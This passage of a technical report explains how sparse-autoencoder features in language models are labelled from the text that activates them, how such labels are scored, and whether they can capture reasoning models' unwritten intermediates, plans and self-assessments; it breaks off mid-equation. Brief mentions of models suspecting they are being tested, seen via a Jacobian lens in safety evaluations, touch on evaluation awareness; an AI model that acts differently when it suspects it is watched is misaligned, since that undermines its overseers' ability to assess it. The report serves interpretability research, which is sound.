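# Input-grounded interpretability and models that compute about their own reasoning

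## How an internal state gets a label from text

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Training a large language model on text sets these numbers but doesn't label them, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they stand for. They usually run the model over a large collection of text, find the passages on which an internal state occurs, and describe what those passages share. A state that occurs on passages about baking gets the label "baking". In this report, input-grounded interpretability means giving an internal state its meaning by describing the text the model has read when that state occurs. The term has no standard definition in the literature, but the practice is widespread there.

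This way of labeling internal states was developed on models that answered questions immediately. Many newer models write out long reasoning first, and some of what they compute as they do may be about the reasoning itself, such as which step to take next, whether the last step was right, or a result they need but never write down. It is an open question how much a description of passages can explain about these states.

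### Tokens, layers and written reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Part of each layer also brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the word "it" can come to hold something about a noun three sentences back.

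After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. The numbers computed during a pass are called activations. They change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

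Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next pass, so the model can use its own output as scratch paper. The steps it writes on the way to an answer are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and the chain it writes on one problem is a reasoning trace. Far into a trace, the model has written most of the text it reads.

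### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons, the individual entries in a layer's list of activations, are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are present at a time. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, spread across many neurons. A feature is one such direction, treated as a single unit of meaning.

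To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. As Han, Xu and colleagues explain in *SAGE* (2025), the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $f$ of feature strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(E\,(x - b_1) + b_2)$$

The decoder then uses that list to build $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of the vector:

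$$\hat{x} = D f + b_3$$

The matrices $E$ and $D$ and the offsets $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. The value of $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A dictionary may hold 16,000 features or several hundred thousand, with a few dozen active on a given token.

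The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even a good labelling method can't label what the dictionary misses.

### From passages to a label

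Researchers first labelled neurons by hand, which does not scale. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used another language model to write the labels (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Atkinson and Feucht describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability* (2024). The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, over 50,000 texts and kept the 20 texts that activated each neuron most. They gave GPT-4 these texts with the activation at every token, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on. To test the description, they gave GPT-4 only that description and some text, and had it predict the neuron's activation at each token.

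OpenAI's announcement of the same title covers all 307,200 neurons of the model. More than 1,000 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction, but the vast majority scored poorly. The poor scores were partly due to using single neurons as the unit to label. On one layer, the team also searched for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, and these averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Sparse autoencoders later supplied many candidate directions without a separate search for each one.

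Most later work builds on the version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), who released their code as Delphi. The method works as follows.

1. Run the model and its SAE over a corpus, here 10 million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For each feature, pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it is active. The simplest choice is the top-activating examples, the snippets in the corpus on which the feature is most strongly active.
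3. Show the snippets to a language model, the explainer, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Ask for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give the description to a scorer, again a language model, and measure how well it predicts the feature on other snippets.

One feature they describe is active in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "circle back". The explainer's label, shortened, is "prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal".

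### Simulation and detection

The fourth step turns a description into something one can get wrong. OpenAI's test is the simulation score. Write $a_t$ for the true activation at token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ for the activation that the scorer predicts from the label. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two over all tokens of all the test snippets together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

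A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relationship with the feature, and 0 means they have no linear relationship with it. The test takes a lot of compute because the scorer must process every token separately.

Detection is a simpler test. The scorer sees the label and a shuffled mix of active and inactive snippets, and answers yes or no for each whole snippet. The answers are often scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active snippets the scorer accepts and the share of inactive snippets it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues justify the switch to yes-or-no answers by arguing that an SAE feature is inactive nearly all the time, so knowing when it is active at all captures most of what there is to predict.

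EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where Delphi originated, illustrates bad labels with a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The eight invented snippets below use this feature to show how the two scores behave. Each snippet has six words, every word counts as one token, and the feature has the same strength wherever it is active. The last three columns show the output of a scorer that applies each label perfectly.

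| Snippet | Feature active | Label: "stop" | Label: "stop" after "don't" | Label: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music now | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The bleeding won't stop by itself | yes | yes | no | yes |
| They don't stop for lunch anymore | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It won't stop raining in Bergen | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The bus stop has moved again | no | yes | no | no |
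| Lorries must stop at the border | no | yes | no | no |
| I don't know the answer yet | no | no | no | no |
| Parliament ratified the treaty in March | no | no | no | no |
| **Detection (balanced accuracy)** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Simulation (correlation)** | | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The first label is too broad. It matches all four active snippets but also two of the four inactive ones, so its detection score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The second label is too narrow. It matches no inactive snippets but misses the two active ones with "won't", so its score is also (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Simulation scores the broad label higher, a bias that EleutherAI points out.

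The scores depend heavily on the choice of inactive snippets. If two random sentences without the word "stop" replaced the snippets about the bus stop and the lorries, the broad label would score 1.00 on both measures. Real runs usually use random sentences, and most features are active on less than a thousandth of a corpus, so a random snippet is rarely similar enough to the feature's active text to expose a label that is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds as many as 50 harder snippets per feature, in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active.

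The label also depends on which snippets the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labeled "the concept of a buffer" from its top-activating examples, with a detection score of 0.74. Snippets from the whole range of activation strengths led to a wider label that also covered cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.54, because it replaced a clear label about food and leftovers with a vague remark about words near prepositions and articles. A label taken from some other feature scores about 0.51. On average, the wider sample gave labels that scored higher. The median detection score for real labels was around 0.75, which is well above chance, but the labels still fall well short of fully describing when a feature is active.

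### How much weight the scores can carry

Two studies from 2026 give reason for caution about the absolute numbers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the features fixed and varied the corpus, the random draw of snippets, the explainer and the wording of the label. Across two models, these choices together affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. Average scores looked steady, but on most measures, including detection, the ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Detection was still the most stable of the four scores they tried. The least reliable was fuzzing, a variant in which the scorer sees snippets with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label.

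Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a reason to distrust fuzzing in particular. The software that built the test marked active and inactive snippets differently, so the marks revealed which snippets were active. On 500 features from GPT-2, a rule that ignored the label and only counted marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when given the number of marks in the inactive snippets. The language models that read the label reached 0.838.

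Labels do hold information about where their features are active. Chen also cut snippets at random places, which removed the clues about position, and had one scorer run the simulation test on 49 features. The correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels swapped between features. But it is hard to tell from a published score how much information a label holds without knowing how well a rule that never sees the label would do on the same snippets.

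### Labelling agents

Delphi writes a label in one go and then grades it. Since 2025, several groups have built agents that test a label before settling on it. In the system of Han and colleagues, a language model drafts four candidate labels from the top-activating examples. To test a label, it writes new text that should activate the feature if the label is right, and runs that text through the model being studied. It then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tries a different test. One feature of the model Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels. The agent tried "won't" and "don't", saw no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". A search through the top examples alone could easily miss this, because they all fit the broader label too.

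In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score labels partly on near misses. Their agent writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets, so an overly broad label scores poorly. On 100 features of a small Google model, the agent reached 91.4%, against 78.3% for the agent of Han and colleagues. Some of that lead is expected, because the newer agent revises its labels using this score. It also writes an output-grounded label for each feature, which describes what the feature makes the model more likely to say.

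Other evidence for agents is weaker than it looks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test competing labels on 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 matched controls. They report that a refined label beat the one-shot label for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model behind the agent. But each one-shot label was compared with up to four refined labels. If all four were included, a random ranking would have put a refined label first 80% of the time. Their individual examples are more persuasive. For one feature, the one-shot label was about knowledge and troubleshooting in technology, and only the refined labels included the fact that the text was informal French.

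Parkhamchuk and Payne inspected Delphi's labels for 50 features and judged 19 faulty. Some were too broad or too narrow, and a few were plainly false. Their own agent, which could form hypotheses and try to refute them, averaged 81.6% on 27 features, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Labels that interpretability researchers wrote carefully, using prompt tests and interventions on the model, had the lowest average, 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's label was "so far", with a detection score of 97.5%. The human label added "thus far" and "to date", explained which word the feature was active on, and scored 59%.

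The pair suspect that many features have no clean one-sentence description. They also point to the scorer, a language model that has trouble applying labels full of qualifications, even when the qualifications make a label more accurate. This explanation fits the "so far" case better. The scorer also influenced their agent. As they revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's, because that style scored higher.

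### Why the method became standard

Cost is one reason the one-shot procedure remains in use for whole dictionaries. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing the labels alone would cost $200 per million features. Agents cost much more. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or at least $390,000 per million, so agents suit a short list of features that someone already cares about. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the one-shot procedure in the benchmark suite SAEBench, where one model writes the label and another predicts from it.

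The other reason is that researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. The main alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, a probe needs a concept and a set of examples labelled for that concept before the work can start. An SAE finds directions without either, and the explainer then describes each direction in words, based on passages from the corpus. This is a considerable advantage when a model may use concepts no human would think to test for.

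Labeling from text is only partly free of prior hypotheses, because an explainer can describe a pattern only in terms it already has. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may read familiar concepts into unfamiliar ones. They also cite work on BERT, an older model, in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the top examples came from.

The length of the passages also sets a limit. In one large dictionary that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15% of the features were never active in 10 million tokens of text when it was split into 256-token passages, compared with 5% when the passages were 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. The explainer is given only 32 tokens at a time, and they expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts, which they left for later work. A reasoning trace can run to thousands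 of tokens, and a feature that tracks how an argument is going would have to draw on far more of it than one 32-token snippet.

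## What it means for a computation to be about the model's own reasoning

Longer snippets would give an explainer a better chance with features that draw on long contexts, but wouldn't help with features that depend on something no reader can see in the text. To judge how common the latter are, we need to define exactly what an input-grounded label means and what makes an internal state "about reasoning".

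### The claim behind an input-grounded label

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label $E$ as the name of a set of texts, written $[\![E]\!]$. If a neuron has the label "years between 2000 and 2003", it should be active on "2001" and on "the year before 2002", and inactive on "pizza". For a feature with strength $f(x)$ at the end of a text $x$, the claim is:

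$$f(x) > 0 \iff x \in [\![E]\!]$$

A neuron's label can fit texts on which the neuron is inactive and miss texts on which it is active. Huang and colleagues checked 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test. The neurons were active on only 64% of the texts that the labels picked out, and the labels covered only 50% of the texts on which the neurons were active. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on one occurrence of "Thursday" and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

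The definition must also require that someone who has the label and the text, but not the model, can tell whether the text belongs to the set. Otherwise "texts on which this feature is active" would be a perfect label for every feature.

Other methods support different claims about the same feature.

| Method | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Input-grounded label | Texts on which the feature is active | The feature is active on texts of this kind and no others |
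| Output-grounded label | Words that the feature makes more likely | The feature promotes words of this kind |
| Causal intervention | The output after someone changes the feature mid-run | The model uses the feature for this task |
| Supervised probe | Activations on examples that people have labelled for a property | The activations hold information about the property |

Input-grounded and output-grounded labels can differ completely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance but makes words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to guess from either one alone.

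Huang and colleagues tested neurons causally, using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's value with its value on a prompt about another year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to fit the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested carried the concepts in their labels.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that probes are also better suited to belief-like states than to goals, because probes need labelled examples and it isn't obvious how to train one for a goal without independent information about what the goal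 is.

Most studies of labels evaluate them against text. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that score labels by simulation and three that score them by intervening on the model.

### Five kinds of state about reasoning

A state is about the model's own reasoning if it concerns the steps that lead to the answer, as opposed to the subject of the question. Suppose a user asks how many tiles cover a floor that is 17 tiles wide and 24 tiles long. A feature for flooring is about the subject. A feature that marks the end of a multiplication step is about the reasoning. States of this sort fall into five kinds:

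- States that track reasoning already written, such as one that is active when a calculation has just ended or when half the steps are done.
- Unwritten intermediates, which are results the model computes and uses inside a forward pass without writing them. The model may have 408 available while it is still reading "17 × 24 =".
- Plans for later words. A model can settle on a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it, and in a trace it may be about to write "Wait" and start over.
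- Assessments of the reasoning, such as doubt, a noticed error, or a suspicion that the question is a test.
- Steps of latent reasoning, in models that feed internal vectors back into themselves instead of writing words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has examples of several of these. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which reads an activation as the words it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the output. In safety evaluations, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". It also showed "damn" when a model had failed to suppress a thought it was told not to have.

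A word can be missing from the text and still be easy to infer from it. Anyone who reads the request to count to five and then "one, two, three" can tell that the model is about halfway. The "damn" is harder to infer, because a reader would first have to know that the model had failed to suppress the thought. Labelling a state depends on whether a reader could work out from the text when it will occur. This is easiest for states that track written reasoning and hardest for steps of latent reasoning, which are not written down.

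Features for the vocabulary of reasoning are also easy to mistake for features of the reasoning itself. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that inserting a few words typical of reasoning into ordinary text activates most candidate reasoning features. A feature that is active on every "therefore", including those in a legal textbook, can have an accurate input label, but we learn little from it about how the model reasons.

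A state can also be about reasoning even if the model can't report it. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* requires much more for introspection. A model's descriptions of itself must match its behaviour or mechanisms, changes to one must carry over to the other, and the model must describe itself better than a different model with the same resources could. An unwritten 408 meets none of these conditions by itself, but it can still determine what the model writes next.

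### The case for breakdown

The case that input-grounded labels break down on reasoning models has three premises:

1. A label drawn from input text captures only what a reader can recognise in that text.
2. For many states about reasoning, there is nothing in the text by which a reader could recognise them.
3. Such states make up most of what reasoning models compute.

If all three are true, input labels miss most of the computation.

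The first premise follows almost directly from the definition, but it doesn't specify the reader. A reader who can multiply recognises more in a trace than one who can't, and a language model given the whole trace recognises more than one given a 32-token snippet. The limit this premise sets therefore changes as labellers improve.

The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* defends the second premise. It argues that activation examples alone are not enough to label features in a model's middle layers, because these layers often hold abstract patterns that may diverge from the input and not show clearly in the output. But this is a claim about abstraction in general, and readers can often recognise abstract things, such as irony.

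The third premise has to be about the states that a reader can't recognise. It isn't enough that most of the computation concerns reasoning. Suppose 70% of a model's features were about its reasoning, and a reader could recognise half of those from the text. Input labels would then miss only 35% of the features. That figure could change a lot if we measured features by their influence on the answer instead of counting them, because a few unrecognisable features might have more influence than thousands of recognisable ones.

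### Every activation depends on the text

A quick reply to the second premise is that in an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, only the text varies from one pass to the next, and chance enters only in the choice of the next token. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), a philosophical paper on what it takes for part of a model to represent something, accordingly writes the residual stream at a given layer and position as $h(s)$, a function of the input tokens $s$.

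A model's activations depend only on its input text, even when that text includes reasoning the model wrote, because the model keeps no record of having written it apart from the text itself. If a user pasted in exactly the same tokens from another model's trace, the activations would be the same. When the model computes 408 before writing it, that computation also depends only on the text up to "17 × 24 =". So each feature is active on a definite set of texts, and some description of that set must exist. The same is true of latent-reasoning models as long as they add no random noise, since the vectors they feed back are computed from the prompt.

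The reply is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that a given feature has a short label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{150}$ different snippets of 32 tokens, and a feature could in principle be active on any subset of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about $10^{94}$ labels of 20 words, so nearly all subsets have no label that short. Real features are far from random subsets, because training favours features that help to predict text, and many of them do have short labels.

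Other features have a short, true description that is no use to a reader. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's model Gemma 2 9B that makes words about reputation more likely. It is active where such words are likely to come next, but they could find no simple description of those texts. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing. They point out that explaining such a feature from its inputs requires approximating the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard when the model is very capable and the task is difficult.

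The shortest true description of a feature like this may be "texts on which this model intends to say X". This describes a set of texts, but a scorer has to predict what the model will do in order to apply it. The scorer can often do this in ordinary prose, because it is also a language model and can guess what comes next. This is much harder when X is the conclusion that a stronger model will reach two thousand tokens later.

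Three different complaints about input labels are therefore worth keeping apart:

- No description exists. This is false for an ordinary transformer.
- No short description exists that a reader could apply without the model. This would be a limit of the method itself, and it is plausible for some plans and unwritten intermediates.
- A short, usable description exists, but the labeller cannot find it. A better explainer, longer snippets or better-chosen inactive examples could fix this.

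A low detection score doesn't reveal whether the description is missing or the labeller failed to find it.

### A feature that is active on 398

Suppose the model in the tile example writes "17 × 24 = 398", when the correct product is 408. A feature is active on 398 (treating the number as one token), and a labeller searches the corpus for other places where it is active. Every snippet contains a wrong number after an equals sign.

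A labeller would write something like "results of calculations" if it didn't check the arithmetic, and "incorrect results of calculations" if it did. The second label is only one word longer, so a short description exists in this case, and the labeller that didn't check failed to find it.

As with the "stop" feature, whether the scores show the mistake depends on which inactive snippets are used. The label "results of calculations" has a detection score of 1.00 if they are all ordinary sentences, but only 0.75 if half of them are correct equations. In the second case, the better label would score 1.00 if the scorer can multiply.

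But a scorer that can't multiply has to guess whether each equation is wrong. With the better label, it accepts half of the active snippets and rejects 75% of the inactive ones (all the ordinary sentences and half of the correct equations). The score is (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.63, which is lower than the score for the less accurate label. The more accurate label can score higher only if both the explainer and the scorer check the arithmetic.

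"Incorrect results" might still be the wrong label. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines how four small language models detect errors in simple sums. All four relied heavily on "consistency heads", parts of the lower and middle layers that check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. These heads can compare the 13 in "5 + 8 = 13" with the 16 in "Jane has 16 apples" without adding anything. The models did most of the arithmetic in higher layers, after this check. Adding activations from higher layers back into lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors. If the feature on 398 works like a consistency head, its label should describe numbers that conflict with other numbers in the text.

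The feature might also compare 398 with a result that the model has computed but not written. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found evidence that a small model can hold such a result. They gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before it writes the answer. One set of probes predicted the first digit of the answer the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the true sum. Both reached over 90% accuracy in the later layers, on a dataset in which the model was wrong half the time.

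A probe might get the true sum by doing the addition itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the two original numbers at layer 5, where they recovered individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes could add, they should have predicted the sum from that layer too, but they predicted it well only from much deeper layers. The researchers think the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into its output than reading a clean copy of the right answer. The experiment also covers only addition, so it makes an unwritten 408 plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

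The table shows what each of the four candidate labels predicts for the last number in the text, assuming that the model can multiply 17 by 24 within a forward pass but may fail on larger numbers.

| Text | Result of a calculation | Number that conflicts with an earlier one | Incorrect result | Result that differs from the one this model computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 398 | active | inactive | active | active |
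| 17 × 24 = 408 | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 17 × 24 = 408, so the answer is 398 | active | active | active | active |
| 4,817 × 6,239 = 30,053,363 | active | inactive | active | depends on the model |

The conflict label predicts no activation on the first text, but it would fit the feature as well as the other labels do if the trace had already reached 408 by another route. In the last row, the true product is 30,053,263, so a reader with a calculator can see that the written result is wrong. To predict a feature that compares the written result with the model's own, the reader would also have to know whether this model can do the multiplication and what it gets, so nobody can apply that label from the text alone, even though it is short.

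A fifth possibility is that the feature is part of a plan to write "Wait". If the model always writes "Wait" after a wrong result and never after a correct one, a feature for the error and a feature for the plan would be active on exactly the same texts. Reading more texts would not distinguish the two, but an intervention could, such as strengthening the feature after a correct result to see whether the model writes "Wait" anyway.

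### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding sets out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, and gives a test for each. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

The first is information, meaning that the activations must carry information about the property. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the amount is the mutual information

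$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty. A probe with a low enough loss on new examples is therefore evidence that the information is there.

The second condition is that the model must use this information for its task. The test is to remove the information, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring each close to 50%. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would mean that the intervention had disturbed something else.

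The third condition, misrepresentation, is that the activation must be able to be wrong about the property. Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because an activation marks "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test this by changing the activation to mark "waltzes" as a noun and checking whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

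Matching a label against input text tests only the first of these conditions. A scorer predicts the feature from the text, whereas a probe predicts the property from the activation, but this difference doesn't matter because mutual information is symmetric. If "incorrect results" predicts the feature on 398 well, the feature carries information about errors. To show that the model uses this information, one would have to remove it and see whether the model stops correcting its mistakes while still writing fluent text.

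Misrepresentation causes a more awkward problem, because input matching counts a state's mistakes as mistakes in the label. Suppose a feature is the model's error signal, but it is active on only 90% of wrong results and also on 10% of correct ones. If tested only on equations, the label "incorrect results" would get a detection score of 0.90 even from a perfect scorer. A labeller trying to raise the score might add qualifications to cover the exceptions, which would make the label a worse account of what the feature is for. This matters most for states that assess the model's reasoning, because they can flag correct steps as wrong.

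*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. Doubt in a reasoning trace could work like this. If checking a step takes little computation, a model might do well with a doubt signal that is active mainly on correct steps, as long as the signal rarely misses a wrong one. Correcting the false alarms would then barely improve the answers, so Harding's test might find no misrepresentation even though the signal is usually wrong.

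The same paper objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes explanations less general. That may be acceptable for a feature like the one on 398. A test on arithmetic can show that the model uses the feature to detect wrong products, but finding out whether it also uses the feature to detect a bad step in a legal argument would take another test.

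## Whether an input label says what a feature does

The argument that input-grounded interpretability breaks down assumes that an input label captures only what a reader can recognise in the text. We can test this assumption on ordinary models, which answer without writing long reasoning first. If their input labels already leave out something important, reasoning is not the cause of the omission.

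### Two features on the same text

Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely. "Cats" and "affectionate words" are both true descriptions of this feature, and neither follows from the other.

This is possible because an SAE learns separate encoder and decoder weights for each feature. Row $e_i$ of the encoder matrix mostly determines the strength $f_i$ of feature $i$, and column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Passages on which the feature is active are evidence about $e_i$. The feature's effect on the output depends on $d_i$ and on what the later layers do with that direction. Training links $e_i$ and $d_i$ only by requiring the rebuilt activation to match the original.

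Suppose a second feature has almost the same encoder row, but a decoder column that makes "vet" and "vaccine" more likely. Both features are active on the same snippets, so an explainer would get the same evidence for each, and a scorer would score both labels the same. Neither a larger corpus nor the kind of near-miss snippets that exposed a bad label for the "stop" feature would help tell the two features apart.

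Features like these make sense because the residual stream at the word "cat" holds information about what the model has read and also information that helps predict what comes next. An SAE that reconstructs the whole vector has to reconstruct both kinds of information.

### Reading the output side

Researchers can study a feature's effect by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations or removing it, then seeing how the output changes. They can also estimate the effect from the model's weights, which takes less compute.

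The cheapest estimate uses the logit lens. A model's last step is to normalise the final residual stream vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit, which the model converts into a probability. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector $h$ at an earlier layer:

$$\ell(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$$

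Vocabulary projection does this to a feature's direction instead of an activation:

$$w_i = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

The highest entries of $w_i$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the top and bottom 50 tokens to an explainer, which writes an output-grounded label. The method takes one matrix multiplication per feature, but it ignores the layers between the feature and the output.

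Their second method, token change, includes those layers. They run the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens, then run it again with the feature fixed at a high value $m$. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the method averages the difference over all positions $n$ in all prompts:

$$\Delta_i(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[z_v^{(n)}(f_i = m) - z_v^{(n)}\big]$$

The explainer then gets the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

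The Jacobian lens (J-lens) takes the later layers into account in a different way. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. For each layer $\ell$, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes how a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ changes the final layer's residual stream at that position and every later one, $t' \geq t$. It then averages these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

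$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[K_{t,t'}\big], \qquad K_{t,t'} = \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, and $K_{t,t'}$ is the Jacobian for one pair of positions in one prompt.

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this average and applies the usual last step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The same map also works on a feature's direction.

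### Why the J-lens averages over contexts

The Jacobian for one prompt combines a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with how the model uses that direction in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency. The invented example below follows one direction through two contexts, ignoring normalisation. The last three columns show how much a small step in that direction raises each token's final score.

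| Token | Logit lens | Context A | Context B | J-lens (average of A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cute | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| vet | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The logit lens gives "cat" because the direction lines up with that token's row of $W_U$. The later layers turn most of this direction into a push towards "cute", which the J-lens detects. The push towards "vet" is almost as strong as the one towards "cute", but it cancels out because its sign changes between contexts.

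*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains what the average guarantees. Let $u_v$ be the readout vector for token $v$, which is its row of $W_U$ with the linear part of the normalisation folded in. To first order, a small step $\delta$ changes the token's score by $u_v^\top K \delta$ in a context with Jacobian $K$. Because expectations are linear, the average change is

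$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_v^\top K\,\delta\big] = u_v^\top J_\ell\,\delta = (J_\ell^\top u_v)\cdot\delta$$

For a step $\delta$ of fixed length, this is largest when $\delta$ points along $J_\ell^\top u_v$. That is therefore the best direction, on average, for a small push towards the token, though it may be a poor one in any particular context.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $d$ of length 1, they show that

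$$\|J_\ell\,d\| = \rho_c(d)\;\rho_\tau(d)\;a(d)$$

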